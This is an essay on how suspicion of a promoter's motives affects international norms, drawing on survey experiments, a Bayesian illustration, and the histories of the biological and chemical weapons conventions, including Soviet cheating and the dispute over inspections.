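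Some participants then read that the accused government had made no comment or had denied the charge. Others read that it had accused the United States of double standards, and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its claims about American conduct. When the accused government cited recent American conduct of the same kind, approval of the US government's behaviour was 18 percentage points lower than when it made no comment, and support for sanctions was 10 points lower. When it cited similar conduct from decades earlier, approval was 13 points lower and support for sanctions was 9 points lower. When it cited something unrelated, the US torture of terrorism suspects, approval was 7 points lower and support for sanctions did not change significantly.

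Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the charge and by 22 when Germany did, although the researchers had expected the charge to do more damage if it came from a friendly country. People apparently judged the facts and paid little attention to who stated them. A rival with obvious motives of its own can therefore discredit a promoter, as long as it can point to something true, recent and relevant.

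Participants also said whether they thought American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. Doubts about that commitment accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval. The feeling that the United States was the wrong country to police others accounted for 12 per cent, and the feeling that it was morally no better than the accused accounted for 5 per cent. These estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they suggest that suspected motives are a large part of why hypocrisy reduces approval.

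A follow-up in January 2022, with 3,200 adults, tested replies from the US government. On election interference, none of the replies made a significant difference, whether the government dismissed the charge, claimed to have been promoting democracy, or said it had changed its policies. On refugees, describing the country's wider humanitarian record reduced the damage to approval by 8 points, and admitting fault while pointing to improvements reduced it by 11.

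These participants were judging their own government. Promoting a norm means persuading foreigners, who may trust that government less. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports a survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that side firmly with neither the West nor its adversaries. A control group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and a third group also read that the International Criminal Court had accused them.

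On average, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russian leaders had committed war crimes and less willing to support sanctions. The court's accusation had almost no average effect on belief. The American accusation's effect on belief depended on trust in the United States. Among people who trusted it less than most of their compatriots did, the accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt by 3.2 points out of 100 if they had doubted it beforehand, and by 4.4 points if they had thought it likely. Belief hardly moved among those with more trust.

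Among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, the court raised belief in that guilt by about 2.8 points, although an effect of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.078). Chaudoin and Lim conclude that governments with little credibility should let international organisations speak for them. In this case, the main benefit would have been avoiding the backlash.

Accusing Russia also made people trust the United States less, and trust fell most among those who already doubted Russia's guilt. Each unpersuasive appeal could therefore weaken the next, which is one way a norm's language could become hollow.

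Both experiments showed criticism to people who might never have looked at it otherwise. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about hostile American criticism of their government's early response to Covid-19. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose the story, and the criticism had no impact on those who chose it. Among people who had chosen something else, reading it increased support for the government and the country in general, but had little effect on their satisfaction with the handling of Covid-19.

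If that holds elsewhere, the backlash to a distrusted promoter will often be smaller than in experiments, because the people most likely to react badly avoid the news. The target government would also have some control over the backlash, since it could publicize the criticism widely if it wanted its citizens to resent a foreign demand.

These experiments measured public opinion, not whether governments kept or broke a rule. The average effects on foreign audiences were small, and a government that already wants to comply could probably ignore shifts of three or four points.

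### How suspicion changes what a warning is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a reasonable listener would care about the promoter's motives. Suppose listeners think there is a 50 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a state calls for a rule to restrain it. A sincere promoter calls for the rule 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it isn't. A strategic promoter always calls for it, because the rule would hurt its rivals either way.

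Let $p$ be the listeners' starting belief in the danger and $s$ the probability they give to the promoter being strategic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives their belief after hearing the call:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{call}) = \frac{p\,[0.9(1-s)+s]}{p\,[0.9(1-s)+s]+(1-p)\,[0.1(1-s)+s]}$$

If listeners think 20 per cent of promoters are strategic, the chance of hearing a call is 0.92 when the danger is real and 0.28 when it isn't. Hearing one raises their belief in the danger from 50 per cent to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28), or about 77 per cent. If they think 80 per cent are strategic, the two chances are 0.98 and 0.82, and belief rises only to about 54 per cent. Listeners then learn almost nothing from the call, even if this promoter is sincere and right.

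The call also makes listeners more suspicious of the promoter. Strategic promoters call more often than sincere ones, so listeners who were 80 per cent sure that this promoter was strategic become about 89 per cent sure after hearing the call.

Now suppose the promoter sends a costly signal by offering to bind itself first. A sincere promoter makes this offer as often as it would have made the call. A strategic one makes it only 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the danger is real, because it would lose more than it gained. With 80 per cent of promoters strategic, the chance of such an offer is 0.26 if the danger is real and 0.10 if it isn't. Belief in the danger recovers to 0.26 / 0.36, or about 72 per cent, even though listeners still think there is a 44 per cent chance that the promoter is strategic.

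Listeners with their own evidence depend much less on the promoter. If their research had already convinced them that the danger was 90 per cent likely, the promoter's call would raise their estimate to 97 per cent when few promoters are strategic and to 91 per cent when many are.

| Share of promoters thought strategic | Call alone, starting belief 50% | Costly offer, starting belief 50% | Call alone, starting belief 90% |
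|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| 80% | 54% | 72% | 91% |

Suspicion lowers belief by 22 points in the first column and by about 5 in the last. A distrusted promoter might therefore achieve more by helping its rivals study a danger for themselves than by repeating the warning.

The example leaves out backlash. Here a strategic promoter's call is uninformative, so it can never push belief below its starting point. Chaudoin and Lim's model allows for that by letting listeners think a source is wrong more often than it is right. If $a$ is the accuracy they expect, their belief after an accusation is

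$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

If $p$ is 50 per cent and $a$ is 30 per cent, an accusation lowers belief to 30 per cent. A government that assumes the opposite of whatever its rival says would respond this way.

A government may also be certain that a technology is dangerous and still refuse a rule that would leave it permanently behind. An offer to give something up works only if the rival can see that the sacrifice is real. When the United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, Soviet officials suspected that it was continuing the work in secret.

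## Why did the biological weapons ban last while the Soviet Union cheated on it?

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use disease to kill or disable people, and keep only defensive research. He did not wait for other countries to do the same, and Soviet officials doubted the promise. In February 1970 he extended it to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile weapons of either kind. The Soviet Union signed it while setting up the largest germ weapons programme any country has run, and broke it for about twenty years. The ban survived, and has 189 member countries according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

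### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

Fear of public criticism prompted the United States to review its chemical and biological weapons policy. The declassified papers in Wampler's collection *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) begin with a memo of 30 April 1969, in which Defense Secretary Laird asked Kissinger for a review because he expected criticism of these weapons to grow. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and people were protesting this at home and abroad. Kissinger ordered a study four weeks later.

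The study raised the question of what germ weapons were for, and few people had a good answer. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, sent him papers arguing that the weapons were dangerous to keep and of little use. Over the summer, a panel of presidential science advisers recommended renouncing them and destroying the stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed this in October and wanted plenty of publicity to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. By mid-November, State Department officials were advising their secretary to side with the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who wanted to keep research for defence and to guard against technological surprise. The two departments disagreed about missile defence in the same period, but their civilian leaders largely agreed on germ weapons.

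The United States could give up biological weapons because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so a second means of mass killing added little. A poor country might gain much more from them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a book review, finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in hostile hands. On this reading, Nixon wanted to persuade other governments that germ weapons weren't worth the effort, even though secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale. That would make the renunciation a case of promoting a norm for strategic advantage, and a rather misleading one. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for the others, and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

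The announcement also had political benefits. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, it was meant to ease Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had never ratified the protocol. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

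The American renunciation of biological weapons was a modest signal of good faith. The government did destroy its stocks between 1970 and 1972, and it let American and foreign journalists watch. But a rival who knew how little American officials valued the weapons would have learned little from their destruction.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain made a separate ban on biological weapons possible. Talks covering both chemical and biological weapons had stalled, mainly because several armies still wanted chemical weapons, so in 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. It presented a draft treaty in July 1969. Nixon put his decision into effect with *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), in which he told officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" as a single subject and committed the United States to support the aims of the British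 draft. In December, Laird sent a memo on terminology that listed "potential humanitarian dividends" among the reasons for keeping the two apart.

A separate treaty on biological weapons suited the United States, which was keeping its chemical weapons. The Soviet Union objected that such a treaty would make chemical weapons look more acceptable, and dropped its objection only in 1971.

The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used germ weapons. The final text dropped this provision and gave members no right to inspect one another. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

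One reason is technical. The equipment and methods that make a vaccine can also make a weapon, so an inspector may be unable to tell which he is looking at. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early discussions of controls even took in breweries. He also cites the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite pictures and soil samples had seemed to link it to weapons, as an example of how badly checks from a distance can go wrong. (The suspicion in that case was about chemical weapons, but the difficulty is the same.)

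The other reason is political. The Soviet Union had long resisted letting foreign inspectors onto its territory, and the United States did not need to insist on inspections because it had already decided it could do without germ weapons, whatever other countries did.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. Its leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to replace the old programme with a much bigger one based on the new science of genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that secretly answered to the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet government was already doing work that the convention prohibited when it signed.

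In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any germ weapons programme of the Cold War. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* says that indignant denials can win over fair-minded people even when the evidence against them is strong. Meselson, for example, found the official story plausible for some years. In 1992 he led a team to the city and traced the deaths to the military site.

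Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had already revealed the secret programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers showing that the Soviet leadership debated the cover-up in private while rebuffing American and British protests. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention. That September his government promised to let American and British visitors see the sites, but the military institutes stayed closed. Since Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia has maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

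### Why did Moscow cheat?

Any answer must be tentative, because the Soviet documents are still secret and the officers and officials who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny it. Most of what historians know comes from scientists on the civilian side, who lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed many of these scientists.

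The KGB, the Soviet security service, told some of these scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that they were catching up with the Americans. A number of them found the claim about American weapons crude and unconvincing, but others may have believed it. Nixon's order allowed any offensive work needed to design defences, which a suspicious reader could take to cover almost anything. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his visit had been superficial.

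Three years later a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. At most they helped sustain it, because Moscow had decided to expand it at least four years earlier.

It is also doubtful that the people at the top were deceived. Zilinskas is confident that the heads of Soviet intelligence had good enough information to know that the American programme was over, though this is his inference and no document confirms it. He adds that military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the generals get money for their projects. Some officers in the Defence Ministry already thought that germ weapons were ineffective and, given the growing nuclear arsenal, unnecessary. Much the same reasoning had prevailed in Washington, and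 Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's renunciation might have strengthened these officers' view.

A stranger possibility is that the United States caused the disbelief itself. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, described how American intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was secretly working for it, to tell Moscow that the United States still had a hidden germ weapons programme. No such programme existed. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time the false reports were reaching it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the programme, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists.)

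If the operation had the effect Garthoff suspected, a government undermined its own norm to mislead a rival. But the timing is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas date the deception to the late 1960s, early enough to have influenced the original decision, while the events of January 1973 came after that decision. They say only that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Zilinskas's later paper lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, and the deception is not among them. Disbelief appears in that list only as a claim scientists made when asking for money.

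There is much better evidence for the scientists' part in the story. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West. Pasechnik said that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the party leadership urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memo but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov told colleagues that the party would never pay for medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named him as the programme's most influential backer, and several said that he cared little about the weapons and wanted power and funds for his field.

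His ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's germ programme since 1954 and had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov told them the Americans had merely moved their work into universities and private companies. Hardly anyone could check this, because the programme was so secret that only a few people on the General Staff knew of it, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military matters, which he left to the Defence Ministry.

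The generals also had strategic reasons. They thought the United States was ahead in nuclear arms, and they had just fought a border conflict with China, which had a far larger population. These concerns may have made a secret weapon that no opponent had prepared for seem worth having, whether or not the United States had a biological weapons programme. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credit and technology, but would continue its military programmes.

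The lack of inspections helps explain how the Soviet Union could sign the treaty and carry on with its new programme. It doesn't explain why the programme started, because the Soviet Union made that decision before the treaty existed. Zilinskas counts the good chance of keeping the programme secret among his six factors, and it stayed secret for well over a decade. But a tougher treaty would not necessarily have stopped the cheating. A Soviet government offered a convention with real inspections would probably have refused to sign, or bargained until the inspections were ineffective. Even in 1992, when the Russian president wanted the programme closed, the military kept foreigners out.

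Bureaucratic interest therefore explains the most about the Soviet cheating, along with military ambition and a treaty that made cheating easy to hide. Distrust of the United States mattered mainly because it gave the programme's supporters an argument that their opponents could not disprove. The deception operation may have made that argument more convincing, particularly by 1973, but no evidence so far shows that it was decisive. The case also fits poorly with the idea that suspicion of a promoter's motives leads to cheating. Moscow had been working on germ weapons for four decades before Washington renounced them, and the treaty began as a British draft, so there is little reason to think Moscow would have complied if another country had led the way.

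### How the norm outlived its largest violation

Secrecy protected the ban as well as the weapons programme, because other governments could not follow a Soviet example they didn't know about. When the proof came, Russia's new president was admitting the violation and promising to end it, which made the cheating look like the misconduct of a government that no longer existed.

The United States publicly voiced suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but did not go back to making germ weapons, so secrecy cannot fully explain why the ban lasted. The United States had stopped making them before there was an agreement, and Soviet cheating did not change its reasons. Its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and germ weapons were no more useful to it than before. Under many arms agreements, each side holds back only as long as the other does, but here selfish motives made U.S. compliance more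 durable because the country did not want the weapons back.

Much the same is probably true of most other members. Lewis argues that germ weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the side that releases them. A country with no use for a weapon will keep a promise not to build it, which is the screening effect von Stein found in the IMF's currency rules. The convention's 189 members are therefore weaker evidence of its power than they seem.

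Known violations are few. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, made germ weapons before the Gulf War of 1991 and hid them from UN inspectors until 1995. South Africa's apartheid government, a full member, ran a small covert programme. In recent years the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of having programmes. These few known cases are weak evidence that violations are rare, because the Soviet programme, the biggest in history, stayed hidden for most of its existence.

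The violators' behaviour is better evidence that the norm has some force. In February 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteria against an aggressor that used them first. His colleagues thought this a serious indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda held that only ruthless capitalist states had such weapons. So the stigma was strong enough to embarrass a government more than thirty years before the convention. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union kept its germ programme more secret than its nuclear one even before it signed the convention, because only the germ programme was about to become illegal.

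The norm against biological weapons did not prevent the Soviet programme, but it made the programme harder to run and less useful. To keep it secret, the Soviet Union had to pay for a false civilian industry and worry about defectors. Secrecy also meant that it could not use the weapons to deter an attack, since deterrence requires the enemy to know about them.

No government has since argued openly that it is entitled to germ weapons. Putin came closest in February 2012, when an article of his listed "genetic" technology among possible future weapons that would be more politically acceptable than nuclear ones. His defence minister promised to carry out the article's proposals. Zilinskas and others pointed out that it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that wouldn't violate the convention. Some Russian commentators defended the idea, but as a response to a breach by the Americans, who they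 claimed were already working on such weapons. Russia has also spent years falsely accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which would be pointless if Russia's audiences no longer thought germ weapons were wrong.

If false accusations become routine, people may stop listening to true ones, which would lead to the rhetorical hollowing of the norm that Scherzinger describes. Inspectors could settle at least some of these disputes, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none, so each government decides for itself whom to believe.

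### The argument over inspections since 2001

Members spent years in the 1990s negotiating a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The administration of George W. Bush rejected it in July 2001, saying that it could not reliably detect cheating and would endanger defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The first objection was serious, because the Soviet Union had hidden weapons work among its vaccine and drug factories. The second looked more self-interested that September, when *New York Times* journalists published an account of secret American research on germ weapons. The government considered the work defensive, but other countries had no way to check.

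The country that had done most to establish the norm was now refusing to let others verify its own compliance. No country left the convention over this, although we would expect serious damage if the norm depended entirely on its promoter's sincerity. The refusal did damage efforts at verification. Talks on the subject went almost nowhere for the next two decades, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, and some specialists came to believe that real verification might be impossible. Fluegel compares the convention to a gentleman's agreement.

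American policy then appeared to change. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Trump had introduced it by blaming the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a phrase many listeners would have taken as a reference to China.

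Few details followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a disarmament specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. When members met in Geneva that December, the American delegation submitted no working paper but held a lunchtime event, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help countries fill in their reports, flag worrying research and "possibly support eventual verification measures". He discussed verification itself only in his last paragraph, which did not mention AI. The officials who spoke with him avoided a question about how anyone would come to trust such a system.

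Fluegel thinks supporters of the convention should take up the offer anyway. He suggests presenting it to the administration as a way to export American AI, since that would give Trump a selfish reason to stay interested, and concludes that the convention "cannot afford to be picky about its champions". The history of 1969 is on his side up to a point. Nixon's motives were mixed as well, and the norm did not suffer much for it. But Nixon was offering to give up weapons, and other countries could accept that without trusting him. A verification system is useful only if the countries it monitors believe its findings, and a system built by one of them for its own commercial advantage would start with a handicap. (How AI might help to verify agreements about AI is a separate problem.)

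Russia's enthusiasm either faded or did not extend to procedure. In December 2025 it blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one of its three planned days. The week before, a working group on strengthening the convention had failed to finish its report. The draft included the idea of a new body to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly legally binding ones.

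The working group met again in 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, delegates had moved closer to agreement on a scientific advisory mechanism by the end of the August session but were still divided over export restrictions (*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

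The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance. The delegates had five days to agree on recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

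## Did equal obligations make the chemical weapons ban stronger?

The biological convention of 1972 did not cover chemical weapons. For another two decades, the main rule against them was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but let states make and store it. In 1993 governments signed a much stricter treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It applies the same ban to every member, including the United States and Russia, which owned nearly all the stocks that members later declared. If equal obligations protect a norm from suspicion, this ban should have fared better than most.

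### A ban on first use

The protocol grew out of an American proposal that other governments thought unfair. In May 1925, more than forty states sent delegates to Geneva to negotiate a treaty on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, asked them to ban exports of gas intended for war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that Burton himself had raised the problem that countries with a chemical industry would keep their gas, while countries without one could no longer buy any. General de Marinis of Italy argued that an export ban without a ban on use would give the producers a disproportionate advantage. Small countries would also have had a new reason to start making gas.

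The delegates dropped the export ban and wrote a ban on use, open to every state. They took most of the wording from a treaty that five naval powers had signed in Washington in 1922. That treaty never took effect because France disliked its clauses on submarines. Elihu Root, the American who drafted the Washington text, had cited Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles, in which the victors of the First World War forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. A clause that the victors had imposed on Germany thus helped produce a rule that applied to them as well.

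American motives in 1925 were mixed. An export ban would have suited a country with a large chemical industry, but the United States then backed the ban on use, even though it recognised that it "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage" if gas warfare ended. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

The Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons was weak. The parties bound themselves only to one another, so the ban did not cover a war against a colony, a rebel group or a state that had not joined. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate. NTI notes that France declared in 1926 that it would no longer be bound towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies broke the rules. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the result as a no-first-use agreement, with no means of verification. Governments could therefore lawfully prepare for gas warfare, and the largest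 ones did so.

### "Civilised" states and the poor man's bomb

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price traces how gas acquired a stigma that high explosives never had. He attributes much of the stigma to accident and power, and argues that the taboo came to symbolize "uncivilized" conduct.

One of the accidents was a publicity campaign by the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which circulated alarming reports about gas after the First World War. In a 1921 headline, the *New York Times* reported that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. By 1926, when the Senate was debating the protocol, members of the service were playing down the danger. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda, but the weapon's own promoters had helped to create that feeling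 and could not easily reverse it.

The role of power is clearest in whom the taboo protected. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, American officers said they had nothing to learn from a colonial war against an unprepared enemy. According to Price's notes, governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, but Britain responded to rumours of gas in the Spanish Civil War by sending diplomats to investigate and warn both sides. Germany and its European enemies did not use gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, for reasons that historians still dispute. People later cited this restraint as an argument in itself. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq, somebody remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, but nobody in the room knew why.

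By then the weapons had spread to poorer countries. In 1984 an American senator explained that some people called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb", because they were cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones. The phrase was meant as a warning, but it also gave poorer countries a reason to resent the nuclear powers, which were asking them to give up gas while keeping their own nuclear weapons. Victor Utgoff, an American analyst whom Price cites, reported that some in the Third World saw this as "the height of hypocrisy".

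Price thinks the taboo is worth keeping. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), he accepts that dying from gas may be no more horrible than dying from other weapons, and that singling gas out makes "conventional" killing seem normal. On this view, a norm can be useful even if its history is partly arbitrary and self-serving.

### The complaint in Paris

Iraq violated the protocol in its war with Iran, using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983. In March 1988 it also used chemical weapons to kill several thousand Kurds in the Iraqi town of Halabja. UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used gas against Iran. The Security Council condemned this but imposed no penalty, and the United States, which did not want Iran to win, went on sharing intelligence with Iraq. Iraq denied using chemical weapons. Although the norm did little to help the victims, BackStory's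 *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a history programme featuring Price, presents the denials as an odd sort of support for it, since Iraq was conceding that the weapons were shameful.

In January 1989, at President Reagan's urging, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the protocol and speed up talks in Geneva on a complete ban. A British minister told Parliament that all of them had promised not to use chemical weapons (Hansard, 1989). Their declaration expressed concern about recent violations but did not name Iraq. On the last day of the conference, a British government laboratory reported traces of mustard gas in soil from Iraqi Kurdistan.

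Much of the argument in Paris was about Israel, which many governments believed had nuclear weapons. Egypt's foreign minister tied any progress on chemical weapons to a parallel ban on nuclear ones, and other Arab states made similar demands. The Soviet Union and the United States refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Rebuff Arabs on Nuclear Issue* reports that the United States did so because it considered the two subjects unrelated and thought linking them would delay a chemical treaty indefinitely. This was probably true, but it also suited the nuclear powers.

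A few months later Kamal (1989), Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, set out the wider objection in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Developing countries, he wrote, feared a treaty "creating two classes of states". States that already had stockpiles would be the "responsible" class, and others would merely be asked to go without chemical weapons. He also worried that rich countries would use the treaty to restrict trade in ordinary chemicals, and would claim more than their share of seats on its governing council.

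The timing of an American budget request gave his argument some support. On the third day of the Paris conference, the US government asked Congress for $85.4 million to produce two new types of chemical munition and develop a third, according to the chronology published with Kamal's article.

Export controls were the other grievance. In 1984 a group of mostly Western countries began to coordinate restrictions on precursors, the chemicals from which others can make poison gas. They called themselves the Australia Group, after the country that chaired them. They met in private, had no charter and admitted no developing countries at first. India's foreign minister said in Paris that he could not accept an export ban that favoured countries with "vast stocks of chemical arms", which was essentially the objection that had sunk Burton's proposal in 1925. (American controls on AI chips are also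 a decision by suppliers that buyers did not negotiate.)

But the suppliers had a real problem to solve. West German firms had helped Libya build what the United States said was a poison gas factory, and American customs officers found in 1988 that 635 tons of a mustard gas ingredient had reached Iran and Iraq illegally. The controls came late and were often evaded. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put the number of countries with confirmed chemical weapons programmes at about 5 in 1984 and more than 20 in 1991. Controls may have slowed some of these programmes, but they did not stop chemical weapons from spreading.

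### What the 1993 convention changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention addressed the main complaint by replacing the two classes of states with the same obligations for every member. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, store or use chemical weapons. Each member is bound separately, so one member's violation does not release the others. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn the reservations that let them retaliate with chemical weapons. The convention took effect in 1997 and gave every member ten years from then to destroy its stocks.

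The Chemical Weapons Convention also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and gave it inspectors, which the biological convention lacks. They make routine visits to declared military sites and to civilian chemical plants. If a member suspects cheating elsewhere, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice.

The United States had championed challenge inspections since 1984, when Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty that would have allowed them almost anywhere. A government risks little by making such an offer while its rival is sure to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, then changed its position. At the Paris conference its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted access to any site except living quarters. In August 1990 the United States reviewed its policy and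 decided it wanted limits on inspections near some of its own installations. Other governments objected that this would create loopholes.

If rhetorical entrapment works, we would expect Washington to have been unable to back down from its own proposal, and to some extent it was. It kept the principle and bargained over the details. GAO describes a British plan that gave the suspected country 48 hours to let inspectors in, and an American plan that gave it 168 hours, which some delegations thought was long enough to remove the evidence. The final treaty allows up to 108 hours, halfway between the two.

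The obligations are not perfectly equal in practice. The 1998 US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain. The convention's governing council has 41 members and no permanent seats, but it reserves some seats for countries with large chemical industries, as Kamal had feared. The Australia Group also continued. None of this restored the two classes of the earlier proposals, though a suspicious government could still find things to complain about.

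### Did the American concession of 1991 win anyone over?

Until May 1991 the United States wanted an exception for stockpiles. It proposed to destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons in the treaty's first eight years and keep the rest until every country capable of making such weapons had joined. A 1990 agreement with the Soviet Union limited each country's reserve to 500 tons of chemical agent. American officials said the reserve would let the United States retaliate against a gas attack and give other countries a reason to negotiate seriously.

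Only the Soviet Union supported the American proposals to keep a reserve of chemical weapons. America's Western allies thought the reserve would discourage an early agreement. Developing countries objected that the treaty would deny them a significant weapon while the United States kept it.

On 13 May 1991 Bush, by then president, gave way and renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the convention took effect (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). In the same statement he committed the United States to destroying its entire stock within ten years, whoever else had joined, and proposed that members refuse to trade in weapons-related chemicals with countries that stayed out.

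Moscow agreed at once to drop the reserve. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1991) shows that New Zealand and Austria praised Bush's announcement in June. But both already wanted a complete ban, so their praise is poor evidence that the concession changed anyone's mind. In August the Geneva conference accepted an American proposal to keep negotiating almost without a break, and it finished the text the following year.

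Egypt is a better test, because it had a serious objection. At the same June meeting its ambassador, Nabil Elaraby, called for an early chemical treaty but kept asking for a Middle East free of all weapons of mass destruction. He complained that some states with large nuclear programmes had stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while others had joined it and given up the option. American officials were also telling GAO that some countries would not ratify a chemical ban while a neighbour had nuclear weapons. Destroying the last 500 tons of American gas did not address Egypt's objection to Israel's nuclear programme.

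When the convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, 130 states signed in the first three days. Most Arab governments refused, in protest at Israel's absence from the nuclear treaty. The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons* reported that Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia signed anyway. The Gulf monarchies signed within weeks, and Egypt is now the only Arab state outside the convention, even though Israel has still not joined the nuclear treaty. The Gulf states had recently faced Iraqi threats of gas attack and relied on American protection, which may have mattered more to them than the convention's terms. The convention's trade restrictions gave all other states a further reason to join.

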